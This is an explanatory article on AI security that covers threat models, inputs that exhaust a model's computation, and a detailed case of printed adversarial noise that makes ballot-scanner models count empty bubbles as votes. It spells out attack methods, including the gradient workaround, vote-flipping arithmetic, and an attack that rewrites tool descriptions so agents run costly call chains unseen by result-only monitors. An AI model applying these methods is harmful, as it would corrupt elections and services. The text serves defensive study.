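# Security of AI systems beyond confidentiality, integrity and availability: adversarial attacks, parameter leakage and critical infrastructure

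## Confidentiality, integrity and availability, and how a trained model differs from ordinary software

Since the 1970s, computer security practitioners have grouped their work under three properties, called the CIA triad. Confidentiality means that nobody reads information without permission, integrity means that nobody changes it without permission, and availability means that the people entitled to the information can use it when they need it. The triad was developed for stored files and for programs that people wrote line by line. Many systems now also contain a machine-learning model, whose behaviour comes from fitting a mathematical function to data. An attacker may be able to get a wrong answer out of such a model without altering it, or to work out its parameters by sending it questions that any customer may send.

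### The three properties

Title 44 of the U.S. Code defines information security as protecting information and information systems from unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction in order to provide confidentiality, integrity and availability.

The statute defines confidentiality as "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure", which covers both personal privacy and proprietary information. For example, the doctor treating a patient may read the patient's medical record, but the patient's employer may not. Access control keeps the employer out by listing the accounts allowed to open the record and requiring a password or other proof of identity. Encryption prevents someone who steals the disk from reading the file.

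Integrity is "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". It includes authenticity and non-repudiation (a sender cannot later deny having sent a message). For example, a bank transfer of 100 euros should not arrive as a transfer of 1,000. To prevent this, the sending bank computes a hash of the message, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the message does, and signs it with a secret key. The receiving bank recomputes the hash and checks it against the signature.

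Availability is "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information". For example, an ambulance dispatcher needs access to the address database during the call. The usual protection is redundancy, such as a second server, a second power supply or a backup copy in another building.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, made confidentiality, integrity and availability formal objectives for federal systems in *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, working from an earlier version of the same statute. The standard defines a loss of confidentiality as "the unauthorized disclosure of information". The definitions in these texts depend mostly on the word "unauthorized", although the integrity clause uses the looser word "improper". The statute defines a security incident more loosely still,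 because a breach of an acceptable-use policy counts even if none of the three properties has failed.

The division into confidentiality, integrity and availability is older than the law. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* sorted security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use, and credited the grouping to security specialists such as Anderson. The categories were broad. Unauthorised release included the unauthorised use of a proprietary program, as well as cases where an intruder sees only the pattern of use and infers some of the content from it. Denial of use ranged from crashing the system to firing a bullet into the computer.

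Saltzer and Schroeder called an act unauthorised when it went against the wishes of the person who controls the information, and only "possibly" against the rules that the system enforces. By that definition, an act can be a violation even if the system permits it. They also thought the biggest complication in a shared computer was that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user.

### What a trained model is

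A machine-learning model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It can be written as f(x; θ), where x is the input (for a photograph, a list of pixel brightnesses) and θ stands for all the parameters. Training sets θ. A computer repeatedly runs the model on examples with known answers, measures the error with a formula called the loss, L, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. Inference is using the trained model on new inputs, with θ fixed.

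The adjustments depend on the gradient. The gradient of a quantity lists how fast that quantity changes as each number feeding into it rises slightly, and taken together the list gives the direction of steepest increase. Suppose an output equals 3a − 2b. Its gradient with respect to the inputs a and b is (3, −2), so a small step of fixed length raises the output most when it raises a and lowers b in the proportion three to two. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters and steps against it:

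θ_new = θ − η ∇_θ L

where η is a small step size. An attacker can leave θ alone and take the gradient with respect to the input instead. For a small change δ to the input,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · ∇_x L

so the input gradient shows which small change increases the error fastest. Nicolas Papernot, then a researcher at Google Brain, described this symmetry at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Security Risks of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2019): the attack is nearly the same calculation as training, with the derivative taken over a different set of numbers. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro (2023), in *Security and Privacy of AI*, draw the same distinction. Altered inputs of this sort are adversarial examples, and the ballot-scanner case shows how attackers compute them.

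When ordinary software such as a payroll system has a bug, the programmer can usually point to the rule it should have followed and fix the code to follow it. Nobody can write down such a rule for deciding whether a picture shows violence. The textbook chapter *Security and Privacy* uses a content-moderation model as its example. The model learns a boundary between violent and harmless pictures from a finite set of labelled images, and this boundary only approximates the one people would draw. The model makes mistakes wherever the two differ, and an attacker can deliberately search for those places. Papernot added that a large share of possible inputs may lie outside anything the training data covered, where the output can be close to random.

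Experts differ on how permanent this is. Papernot was optimistic, arguing that machine learning, like cryptography, is largely mathematics, and that cryptography made progress once researchers had formally specified what the adversary and the defender could each do. Six years later, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) reported in NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, that the algorithms in wide use still had no information-theoretic security proofs. They noted that researchers had begun to publish theoretical limits on common defences, and that the support for most defences is that they have worked in tests. The analogy with cryptography is also weakened by the fact that a cipher's correct behaviour is defined for every input, whereas Papernot conceded that success is hard to define formally for a picture classifier.

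### Threat models

Whether an attack matters depends on what the attacker knows and can reach, which a threat model sets out in advance. Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities for attacks on predictive models. Five are control over some of the training data, the labels on that data, the model's parameters, the source code, and the inputs at the time of use. The sixth is query access, the ability to send inputs and see the answers, which is all an ordinary customer of an online service has.

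Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system, including its parameters, and can calculate gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only inputs and outputs, but can still make small changes to the inputs and watch how the outputs change. The attacker can also train a surrogate, an approximate copy of the model, and develop an attack on the copy before trying it on the original. Grey-box attacks lie in between, for instance when the attacker knows a model's design but not its weights. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to see how a system fares against the most dangerous opponent. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, because they go through interfaces that exist for normal use.

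Poisoning corrupts the training data or the model itself before the model goes into service. It can leave a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Someone can later activate the backdoor by sending such an input, without changing any file.

### Information technology and operational technology

Most of the cases concern equipment as well as data. Office computers, mail servers and databases are information technology (IT). NIST defines operational technology (OT) as systems that detect or cause a direct physical change by monitoring or controlling devices and processes. Examples include industrial control systems, building automation and transport systems. Every critical infrastructure uses OT.

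Operational technology has different security priorities from ordinary IT. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), which the agency began revising in January 2026, treats performance, reliability and safety requirements as constraints on security measures. LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026), a set of lecture notes on the guide, gives the usual ranking, with availability first and confidentiality below it. Availability comes first because an operator cannot take the controller of a running turbine offline for a night to install a patch, as a company can with its mail server. Putting availability first does not deal with a controller that runs on time but gives the wrong instruction.

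### Applying the triad to models

The controls described above all concern permission. An access list specifies who may read a file, a signature shows whether anyone has changed it, and redundancy keeps a service going when someone tries to block it. None of them governs a trained model's behaviour, which nobody wrote down and which permitted inputs can exploit. A signature on a weights file proves that these are the weights the developer shipped, but it doesn't show how the model will respond to an unusual picture.

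Specialists have mostly dealt with this by broadening the three terms. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on predictive models into availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise, and add a further class, misuse, for generative models. Privacy compromise broadens confidentiality to cover leaks of training data and of a model's weights or architecture, including leaks through the model's ordinary answers. An integrity violation is any deliberate interference that forces the system "to misperform against its intended objectives" and to give the predictions the attacker wants. In the statute, by contrast, integrity concerns the improper modification or destruction of information. Under NIST's newer definition, an adversarial example violates integrity even though it changes no stored data.

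The three categories also overlap when they are extended to trained models. *Security and Privacy* counts the same kind of altered input as an integrity problem when it gets a forbidden picture past a moderation model, and as a confidentiality problem when it gets a stranger past a face-recognition login. Poisoning that makes a model useless for everyone counts as an attack on availability, even though the service still answers every request promptly. The label therefore depends on what the model was protecting, and a defender learns little from it about where the weakness was.

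### Inputs that exhaust computation

Trained models have given attackers a new way to make a service unavailable. This is true even though availability seems to be the property that least needs redefining for models, since a service is either up or down. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts from the observation that a neural network can need very different amounts of time and energy to process two inputs of the same size. Averages hide this difference, and an attacker can aim for the inputs that use the most time and energy.

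One source of the gap is that language models split text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, and the work grows with the number of tokens rather than the number of letters. "Athazagoraphobia" has 16 characters and typically becomes 4 tokens, but with one typing error it becomes 7. The string "A/h/z/g/r/p/p/i/", also 16 characters long, becomes 16 tokens. Longer outputs also take more computation, because the model produces them one token at a time and each step takes in everything before it. A second source is hardware that saves energy by skipping multiplications by zero, because an input that produces fewer zeros inside the network reduces the saving.

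Shumailov and colleagues searched for inputs that take a model the most time or energy to process, following gradients when they had white-box access and using a genetic algorithm when they had black-box access. The algorithm starts from a pool of random inputs, measures the time or energy each one takes, and evolves the pool towards those that take the most. The resulting inputs often raised both delay and energy use by a factor of 30 for language models, but the effect on image models was much smaller. A 50-character input raised the response time of Microsoft Azure's translation service from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds.

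A classical denial-of-service attack floods a system with traffic, and network operators respond by limiting the rate and size of requests. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that a latency attack can get past these limits with a single well-formed request of ordinary size, because the excess computation happens inside the model. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, are more exposed to such attacks. One attack in their survey, ReasoningBomb, made these models produce an average of 18,759 tokens, six to seven times the normal amount. Another, Beyond Max Tokens, targeted agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools. It changed only the text describing the tools, and the agents then made such long chains of calls that the cost of a query rose by up to 658 times. The agents still finished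 their tasks, so a monitor that checked only the results would not have detected the attack.

When an attack drives a model to its configured maximum length, the reported multiple mostly reflects how far the operator set that maximum above the length of a normal answer. A slowdown also does not necessarily make a system fail. Gu and colleagues describe an attack on the object detectors used in self-driving cars that fills a scene with phantom objects, each of which the software must compare with the others. The most aggressive form raised the number of candidate objects from 101 to about 19,000, but total processing time rose only from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds. That exceeded the 30-millisecond limit the attack's designers had adopted, but the attack also wiped out most of the real detections, which makes it easier to notice. A stealthier form kept 64 per cent of the real detections and took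 24 milliseconds, within the limit. Gu and colleagues also cite an independent evaluation in which none of four published attacks on detectors worked on other versions or sizes of the target model.

A small increase in demand can do more harm than a large one if the system is already close to capacity. Some services answer easy requests on a local device and send those the device is uncertain about to a larger model in the cloud. An attack called GateDrain altered images slightly so that the device became uncertain about nearly all of them, which raised the share sent to the cloud from 46.3 to 99.9 per cent. Demand on the cloud model only about doubled, but in a simulated deployment already close to capacity, the 99th-percentile delay for other users' requests grew more than tenfold.

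Gu and colleagues favour a work budget, which limits the computation any one request can trigger. The limit has to apply to what enters the slow step, because a detector that compares 19,000 candidates and then reports only the best hundred has already used the computing time. Legitimate but difficult requests may also exceed the limit.

### Three questions for each case

The translator shows how to take such a failure apart. Microsoft's service accepted a short text from someone entitled to send one. Nobody read a secret or altered a file, and whatever checks the service made on accounts and on the length of requests had no reason to object. The response still took 6,000 times as long as it should have. Whether that amounts to blocking without permission depends on whether permission to send a text includes permission to send that one, which is the ambiguity Saltzer and Schroeder left open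 in 1975. The same three questions apply to a ballot scanner, a power grid or a stolen set of weights:

1. Did anyone read, change or block anything without permission?
2. Which ordinary control held?
3. What went wrong all the same?

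## Ballot scanners: printed noise that changes how a vote is read

Voters mark a paper ballot by hand in about 69 per cent of US elections, according to Verified Voting figures cited in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, 2026). The voter fills in a small oval, called a bubble, next to a candidate's name, and a scanner classifies each bubble as marked or blank. Trained models can do this very accurately, but researchers at the universities of Connecticut and Rhode Island have shown that faint noise in the printing of a ballot can make some of them count an empty bubble as a vote. The researchers attacked only models they had trained themselves, not scanners that election offices use.

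### How a scanner reads a bubble

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes two scanner designs. An optical lens scanner has one light sensor for each column of bubbles. Black rectangles along the edge of the page, called timing marks, show the machine where each row is. As a row passes, the sensors measure how much light the paper reflects. A filled bubble absorbs more light than an empty one, and the machine records a mark when the reading crosses a threshold.

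A full-image scanner photographs the whole page. At 200 dots per inch, a letter-sized sheet becomes a grid of 1,700 by 2,200 pixels. Software corrects the stretching caused by the rollers changing speed, lines the page up with a reference ballot, corrects the colours and cuts out a small picture of each bubble. In the Connecticut data, each picture is 40 by 50 pixels, which gives 2,000 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The last step is to classify each picture as marked or blank.

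Machine learning is meant to help with this last step, because many voters don't fill in bubbles neatly. They tick them, cross them, scribble over them or rest a pen on the paper while thinking. Election officials call these marginal marks, and states have different rules for interpreting them. A tick and an accidental pen rest can absorb similar amounts of light, so measuring darkness alone may not separate them. In 2021 Barretto, Halderman and colleagues proposed using convolutional neural networks, which detect small patterns such as edges and strokes and combine them into larger shapes. Mahmood and colleagues report that these networks reached up to 99.9 per cent accuracy on hand-labelled ballots.

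### Calculating the noise

An attacker who knows a model's parameters θ can set up the search for an adversarial example as an optimisation problem:

maximise L(x_adv, y; θ) subject to ‖x_adv − x‖_p ≤ ε

Here x is the clean picture, y is its correct label, x_adv is the altered picture and L is the loss. The attacker wants the largest possible error from a change no bigger than ε.

The norm, written ‖·‖_p, fixes what "bigger" means:

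- The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. A limit of 16/255 lets every pixel move by 16 of the 255 steps between black and white.
- The l1 norm adds up the changes over all pixels. A limit of 20 allows as much total change as turning 20 of the 2,000 pixels from white to black.
- The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it penalises one large change more than many small ones.
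- The l0 measure counts how many pixels change, however much each one does.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way of solving the problem. Despite the name, it climbs the loss here:

1. Start from the clean picture, or from a random point within the limit.
2. Hold θ fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Move each pixel a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
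4. Pull any pixel that has moved too far back to the limit, and keep all values between 0 and 1. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2.

For the l∞ norm, one round is

x_(k+1) = Π[ x_k + α · sign(∇_x L(x_k, y; θ)) ]

where Π stands for the projection. In one of their tests Mahmood and colleagues used 20 steps of 0.00155 with a limit of 0.031, so 20 steps in the same direction take a pixel exactly to the limit. For most of their results they used APGD, a version that adjusts the step size as it runs.

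The simplest model in the two studies, a linear support vector machine (SVM), shows why such small changes are enough. It multiplies each of the 2,000 pixels by its own weight, adds the results to a constant and checks whether the total is above zero. An attacker who shifts every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the total by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. If the weights average 0.05 in size and ε is 16/255, each pixel moves the total by about 0.003 on average, and all 2,000 together move it by about 6.3.

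### An attack through the print shop

Both studies assume an attacker who has broken into a company that prints ballots. Kamal and colleagues note that ballot printers are often small firms without strong cybersecurity teams. The attacker adds noise to the empty bubble beside a favoured candidate before the ballots go out to voters. All blank bubbles on a ballot are supposed to look the same, so the attacker can compute one noise pattern and print it many times.

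A printer can only make empty bubbles register as marks, because the ballot is printed before the voter fills it in. If the voter leaves the race blank, the scanner counts a vote that nobody cast. If the voter chooses the favoured candidate anyway, nothing changes. If the voter chooses someone else, the scanner finds two marks in one race and reports an overvote.

The attack is white-box, so the attacker needs the model's parameters. Both teams defend this assumption by citing version 2.0 of the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG), the federal standard for voting equipment, which requires manufacturers to disclose how their machines classify a mark. The sentence Kamal and colleagues quote forbids proprietary specifications but does not mention trained weights, so a manufacturer might comply and still keep the weights private. The attacker would then have to steal them or prepare the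 noise on a surrogate model.

The attacker changes the ballot stock without permission but doesn't breach any of the scanner's controls. Texas, for example, requires officials to verify each machine's software by comparing its hash with the expected one, according to *Examination Report on the Hart Verity Vanguard 1.0 Voting System* (Appel, 2025). Andrew Appel, a Princeton computer scientist, wrote the report as one of the state's examiners. In this attack, the hash would match, the machine's seals would be intact, and the approved software would misread the altered ballots.

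### The first study: data and models

Mahmood and colleagues built four datasets, using an optical lens scanner to label every image. The first holds 42,679 greyscale pictures of plain bubbles, 35,429 blank and 7,250 filled. The second adds 423,703 artificial marginal marks called swatches, which are patches of random noise designed to fall near the point where such a scanner switches from "blank" to "marked". The other two are colour versions of the first two.

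The team trained six models. The smallest was the SVM, with 2,001 parameters. Next in size were three convolutional networks, SimpleCNN, ResNet-20 and VGG-16. The largest were two vision transformers, Twins and CaiT, with nearly 57 million parameters each. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and learns which patches to weigh against each other.

After training on plain bubbles alone, every model read plain bubbles almost perfectly but scored below 80 per cent on validation data that included swatches. Adding swatches to the training data raised the five neural networks to between 91 and 94 per cent but left the SVM at 60 per cent, which Mahmood and colleagues consider too inaccurate for real use. This matters for interpreting their attack results because the SVM was also the easiest model to fool.

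### When rounding errors look like robustness

Standard attacks on the convolutional networks seemed to fail. With the noise limit set at 255/255, ResNet-20 still classified 64.4 per cent of the pictures correctly when trained on the combined data, and all of them when trained on plain bubbles. Those results cannot be right, because a working attack should reduce accuracy to zero at that limit. The attacker can turn any pixel into any shade, and so replace a blank bubble with a picture of a filled one.

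Mahmood and colleagues traced the problem to rounding. The last layer of each network produces two raw scores, z₁ for "marked" and z₂ for "blank", and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

ŷ_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂))

With cross-entropy, the usual loss, the gradient at this point is (ŷ − y)·W, where ŷ is the model's output, y is the correct answer written as (1, 0) or (0, 1), and W holds the layer's weights. For one marked picture the scores were 49.2 and −48.6. The probability of "blank" should have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but 32-bit numbers lose precision below about 10⁻³⁸ and the calculation returned 0. The model's output was therefore exactly (1, 0), the same as the correct answer, so ŷ − y was zero. Each earlier layer multiplies by that zero, so the gradient for the picture is also zero and PGD has no direction to move in. A similar-looking picture with scores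 of 18.5 and −18.1 gave a usable gradient.

The effect was common. ResNet-20 trained on plain bubbles gave a zero gradient at the first step for all 1,000 test pictures, though the SVM gave no zero gradients on plain bubbles. Researchers call this effect gradient masking and had previously found it in models with added defences. Mahmood and colleagues believe they were the first to find it in undefended models. They expect other bubble classifiers to show it too, because it comes from widely used number formats.

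They solved the problem by replacing the loss with the difference between the two raw scores:

L = −(z_correct − z_other)

This formula has no exponentials, so the gradient does not vanish when the model's output is close to certain. With the new loss, ResNet-20 trained on the combined data scored 0 per cent at every noise level tested, starting from 4/255. A test laboratory that ran only the standard attack would have judged the model fairly robust. The check at 255/255 takes little effort and exposes the error immediately.

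### From the screen to the paper

A real attacker has to get the noise through a printer and a scanner. Laser printers imitate grey with patterns of black dots (dithering), so the scanned bubbles come out darker and rougher than the originals. Even without an attack, this reduced accuracy to between 75 and 86 per cent in the four models checked. Mahmood and colleagues then added a second network, a denoiser, to clean up the image before each model read it, and the neural networks' accuracy rose back above 99 per cent.

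With l∞ noise of 16/255, which the team judged invisible on paper, the SVM misread all 500 printed blank bubbles and CaiT misread 86 per cent. Twins misread 16 per cent and ResNet-20 about 4 per cent. SimpleCNN and VGG-16 read every printed bubble correctly, although the same noise had made both models misread every bubble on screen.

Kamal and colleagues extended the work to six attacks using different norms. They replaced the swatches with more realistic pen rests, ticks, crosses and scribbles, and tested the SVM, VGG-16, ResNet-20 and CaiT. On this data the three neural networks read more than 99 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly and the SVM 98 per cent, though the SVM misread about a quarter of the crosses. The team ran each attack against each model at six noise levels, printing and scanning 500 blank and 500 filled bubbles each time, for a total of 144,000 printed examples.

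The table gives each model's accuracy under the attack that worked best on it, at noise levels the study treats as imperceptible. The last column is calculated from the printed results.

| Model | Lowest accuracy on screen | Lowest accuracy on paper | Share of blank bubbles misread on paper, if all errors are on blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT | 49.8% | 50.1% | 99.8% |
| SVM | 50.0% | 55.2% | 89.6% |
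| VGG-16 | 0% | 70.8% | 58.4% |
| ResNet-20 | 0% | 97.1% | 5.8% |

A model that scores 50 per cent on this test is probably reading every bubble as filled, which is worse than guessing. Half the test bubbles are filled and half are blank, so such a model gets every filled bubble right and every blank one wrong. Guessing would also give about 50 per cent, but CaiT's score stays at 50.0 per cent when the l1 limit rises from 20 to 200 and then to 2,000, which would be a strange coincidence if it were guessing. Kamal and colleagues also report that models commonly misread all the blanks at a noise level where they still read all the filled bubbles correctly. This is to be expected, since a little noise can add a false trace of ink but cannot hide a solid patch of it.

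Results on screen did not reliably predict results on paper. ResNet-20 and VGG-16 failed completely on screen, but ResNet-20 was the most robust of the four models on paper. The l2 and l∞ attacks worked best on screen, whereas on paper l1 noise worked best against the three neural networks and l2 noise against the SVM. Kamal and colleagues examined whether the explanation was how faithfully the printer reproduced each kind of noise, but none of the three standard similarity measures they used predicted which attacks would work. The printer reproduced l0 noise most faithfully by two of the measures, yet that noise had almost no effect. CaiT was the least robust model on paper despite being the largest.

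To decide what counted as "imperceptible", six election security experts looked at printed examples and chose the strongest noise they considered undetectable for each attack and model. The study then applied the most common choice across all four models, which was 20 for l1 noise. For CaiT, however, five of the six had chosen 4 and the other had chosen 2. At a limit of 4, CaiT's accuracy on paper was 74.6 per cent, so it misread at most about half of the blanks. VGG-16's figure also comes from noise stronger than most of the experts accepted. Only two accepted a limit of 20 for that model, and at 8 its accuracy was 94.4 per cent. CaiT was still vulnerable, because l2 noise at a limit of 2, which four of the six experts would have accepted, reduced its accuracy to 50.3 per cent.

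The attacks could also improve. Mahmood and colleagues computed their noise from the classifier alone, and they note that a later attack could include the denoiser in front of it. Commercial offset presses also print more cleanly than the office laser printers used in these tests.

### How many ballots it would take

Kamal and colleagues derive a formula for the number of altered ballots that would reverse a result, assuming that the scanner misreads every altered bubble and that the election office discards double-marked votes. In a race with 100,000 ballots where 48 per cent of voters choose B, 47 per cent choose A and 5 per cent leave the race blank, B should win by 1,000 votes. To reverse this result, the attacker prints noise in A's bubble on some of the ballots.

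An altered ballot then reduces B's lead by one vote in two situations. If the voter chose B, the scanner finds two marks and B loses the vote. If the voter left the race blank, A gains one. Nothing happens if the voter chose A. The average loss per altered ballot is therefore

d = 0.48 + 0.05 = 0.53

B's expected lead after the attack is Δ − p_c·d, where Δ is B's original lead as a fraction of all ballots, here 0.01, and p_c is the fraction of ballots altered. The expected lead reaches zero at p_c = 0.01/0.53, or about 1,890 ballots, which gives the attacker even odds of erasing that lead.

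Better odds require a margin for chance. The model treats each voter as an independent random draw, so B's actual lead varies around 1,000. To win with a given probability, the attacker needs

Δ − p_c·d + z·√(V/N) ≤ 0

where N is the number of ballots, z is 1.645 for a 95 per cent chance, and V is the variance of a single recorded vote:

V = (1 − p_c)·v₀ + p_c·v₁ + p_c(1 − p_c)·d²

The variance is about 0.95 for an unaltered ballot (v₀) and about 0.25 for an altered one (v₁). V is about 0.94, so the lead has a standard deviation of about 306 votes. The attacker has to overcome the original 1,000-vote lead plus 1.645 × 306, or about 504 votes. Dividing the total of 1,504 by 0.53 gives about 2,840 ballots.

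### Testing the assumptions

The formula assumes that the scanner misreads every altered bubble. If it misreads only a fraction of them, the attacker needs to alter proportionally more ballots. Based on the last column of the table, the attacker would need to alter about 3,230 ballots for even odds against VGG-16 and about 32,500 against ResNet-20, which is nearly a third of all ballots cast.

The assumption about double marks matters more. Of the 0.53 votes that each altered ballot takes off B's lead, 0.48 come from discarding the votes of B's own supporters. But a scanner in a polling place should return a double-marked ballot to the voter, who can ask for a new one. If all of these voters did so and the scanner read their new ballots correctly, only the blank votes would help the attacker. The attacker would then need to alter 20,000 ballots for even odds, and poll workers would notice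 because 9,600 of B's voters would be told they had voted twice in a race where they had filled in one bubble.

Mahmood and colleagues report that, in their experience, voters often resubmit the same ballot instead of asking for a new one. In their own illustration, they assume that 30 per cent do. Applied to the race above, that rate gives even odds at about 5,150 altered ballots, with about 2,470 returned to B's voters. A voter who mails a ballot is not there to take it back, so the election office has to decide what to do with it. Staff who look at the paper will see a single filled bubble.

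The attack is better suited to races that many voters leave blank. Mahmood and colleagues think it unlikely to affect a presidential race, in which almost every voter marks a choice. In Nevada's 2020 state legislative races, however, about 12 per cent of voters left the choice blank. In a race with that many blanks and a margin of two percentage points, they calculate that noise on every ballot could move the margin by about 2.5 points even if the scanner misread only one altered bubble in ten. Across five battleground states in 2020, they counted 21 of 776 state legislative races with margins within 2 per cent.

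The formula also understates the role of chance. Votes are not independent, because whole districts swing together, and an attacker has to choose how many ballots to alter before the election, using polls or past results. Altering more ballots to allow for this creates more overvotes, while altering too few may give A only a narrow win. In the example, the 95 per cent attack leaves A ahead by only about 500 votes, or 0.5 per cent. Mahmood and colleagues note that results below that margin often trigger a hand recount.

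### Which systems have certification, and whether they use machine learning

Both teams say they did not attack any model used in US elections. Mahmood and colleagues added that no manufacturer yet had certification to VVSG 2.0, so details of how new scanners classify marks were not available. The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC), which runs the federal certification programme, has since certified several systems to that standard. It announced the first, Hart InterCivic's Verity Vanguard 1.0, in July 2025 (EAC, 2025). By January 2026, two of the 88 entries in the agency's *Certified Voting Systems* (2026) met VVSG 2.0: Hart's system and Smartmatic's VSR1 2.1. Hart received a certificate for version 1.1 in June 2026. On 28 September 2026 the non-profit manufacturer VotingWorks (2026) announced certification of its own system, the first open-source one to achieve it.

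The guidelines are voluntary for the states, but almost all states require certification to some version of them. In the CITP Blog's *New Voting Machine Purchases Should Be VVSG 2.0 Certified* (2026), Appel writes that every machine bought before 2025 met only older versions, whose security requirements he calls extremely weak. He had doubted that a new standard would change much, but was encouraged when he examined Verity Vanguard for Texas. He found a few flaws, but judged its security nearly state of the art for a consumer-grade device. Better protection against hacking would not stop the printed-noise attack, which does not alter the machine's software.

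Hart's system may use machine learning for a different task. Some voters make their choices on a touchscreen, which prints a list of the chosen candidates. The scanner reads this list by optical character recognition (OCR), and EAC's *Certificate of Conformance* (2026) for version 1.1 lists the open-source OCR program Tesseract. Tesseract has included a neural network alongside an older method since its fourth version, and the certificate does not specify which of them Hart uses. According to Appel, the printout also carries a QR code with a hash of the voter's selections as a safeguard. If the scanner misreads a name, it can detect the error because the hashes will not match, but a bubble filled in by hand has no second record to check against.

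The certificate gives no method for classifying hand-filled bubbles, so it is unclear whether Hart uses a trained model for them. VotingWorks publishes its source code, so outsiders can check whether it uses one. Mahmood and colleagues make this kind of disclosure their first recommendation to manufacturers. Because voting equipment stays in service for many years, a vulnerable model would too.

### Making the model harder to fool

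The most widely used defence is adversarial training. At each training step, the developer runs an attack such as PGD against the current model, then trains the model on the altered pictures with their correct labels. Mahmood and colleagues cite a 2023 defence, then among the best, that kept 70.69 per cent accuracy under white-box attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Bubbles are much simpler than photographs, so this figure is weak evidence of how a defended ballot model would perform, and neither ballot study trained one. Ballot scanning also needs a higher standard than image research, where 70 per cent accuracy under attack counts as a success, because even 90 per cent can be too low in a close race.

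Certified defences use proof instead of testing to guarantee that no change within a stated limit can alter the output for a given picture. For the SVM, the proof follows from the calculation above. Noise of at most ε per pixel cannot move the total by more than ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so it cannot change the reading of any bubble whose total is further than that from zero.

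Deep networks need other methods, such as randomised smoothing, which runs the network on many copies of a picture, each with random noise added, and takes the majority answer. If a share p of the copies gets that answer, and the noise has standard deviation σ, then no change with an l2 size below σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the majority, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. To cover the l2 limit of 2 in Kamal and colleagues' tests with a 99 per cent majority, σ would have to be about 0.86, close to the full range from black to white. A solidly filled bubble might still be readable under that much noise, but the thin ticks that are the reason for using a model would be harder to read.

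The same conflict appears in the experiments. On screen, the SVM trained only on plain bubbles withstood all l∞ noise up to 32/255, but after training on swatches it misread every blank bubble at 4/255. Mahmood and colleagues explain that learning to count faint marks moves the model's boundary closer to blank paper, so less noise is needed to cross it. They argue against going back to plain bubbles because an election office cannot accept a scanner that misreads real voters' ticks and crosses.

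A simple light sensor is less vulnerable to this noise. Noise with an l1 limit of 20 changes the total darkness of a bubble by at most 1 per cent of the full range, and l∞ noise of 16/255 changes it by at most about 6 per cent. A scanner could therefore compare the model's answer with a darkness measurement and send any bubble on which they disagree to a person. Neither study tested this combination, but Mahmood and colleagues recommend a related measure, a screen that privately warns voters when their ballot contains a marginal mark.

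### Checking the paper

The other approach is to assume that a scanner may be wrong and check its result against the ballots. Such a check works especially well against this attack because the noise has to be invisible, or voters would complain. A person counting by hand therefore doesn't see it either, and counts an empty bubble as empty.

A full hand count is slow, so some states use risk-limiting audits, in which officials read a random sample of paper ballots by hand. If the sample supports the reported winner strongly enough, they stop. Otherwise they keep drawing ballots until the evidence is strong enough or they have counted every ballot. The risk limit is the largest chance that a wrong result passes the audit.

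In the example with 2,840 altered ballots, the scanner's record is wrong on about 1,500 of the 100,000. If auditors compare individual ballots with the scanner's record of each, a random sample of 200 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one error. One error would not overturn the result, but the auditors would have to keep sampling. This comparison needs a number on each ballot that links it to its record, and Hart sells an optional printer that adds these numbers.

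Auditors have to look at the paper ballots. In the CITP Blog's *Ten ways to make voting machines cheat with plausible deniability*, Appel warns against audits that use the scanner's stored images, because hacked software could supply false ones. Printed noise is a milder case because the scanner's software has not been hacked. Its images are accurate, and a person who looks at them will see an empty bubble, but running them through the same model again would repeat the mistake.

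Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer, and John Wack of NIST called the general principle software independence. A voting system is software-independent if an undetected change or error in its software cannot cause an undetectable change or error in the outcome. The definition covers errors from any source, including a model that misreads ballots, a hacked program or an ordinary bug. They call a system strongly software-independent if officials can also correct the error without rerunning the election. Hand-marked ballots allow this if officials keep them safe, because a recount recovers the votes.

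Machine-marked paper is weaker evidence. Georgia's touchscreens print a QR code and readable text, and the scanners count the QR code, which voters can't read. According to AJC's *Georgia lawmakers punt fight over voting machines to 2028* (2026), the legislature had banned counting by QR code from July 2026 but postponed the ban to January 2028. In the meantime, officials check the text on ballot images and audit samples of the paper by hand, which can catch a QR code that differs from the text. If the touchscreen printed the wrong name in both places, only the voter could have noticed, and Appel cites several studies in which voters did not check such printouts carefully.

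An audit also shows only that the result was wrong. Mahmood and colleagues note that finding the cause can be difficult or impossible, and investigators who found correct software in the scanner might not suspect the print shop. Software independence makes an error detectable, but somebody has to look for it. In 2025 Texas had a pilot programme for risk-limiting audits and a legal goal of introducing them in full.

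## Power grids: false measurements and manipulated forecasts

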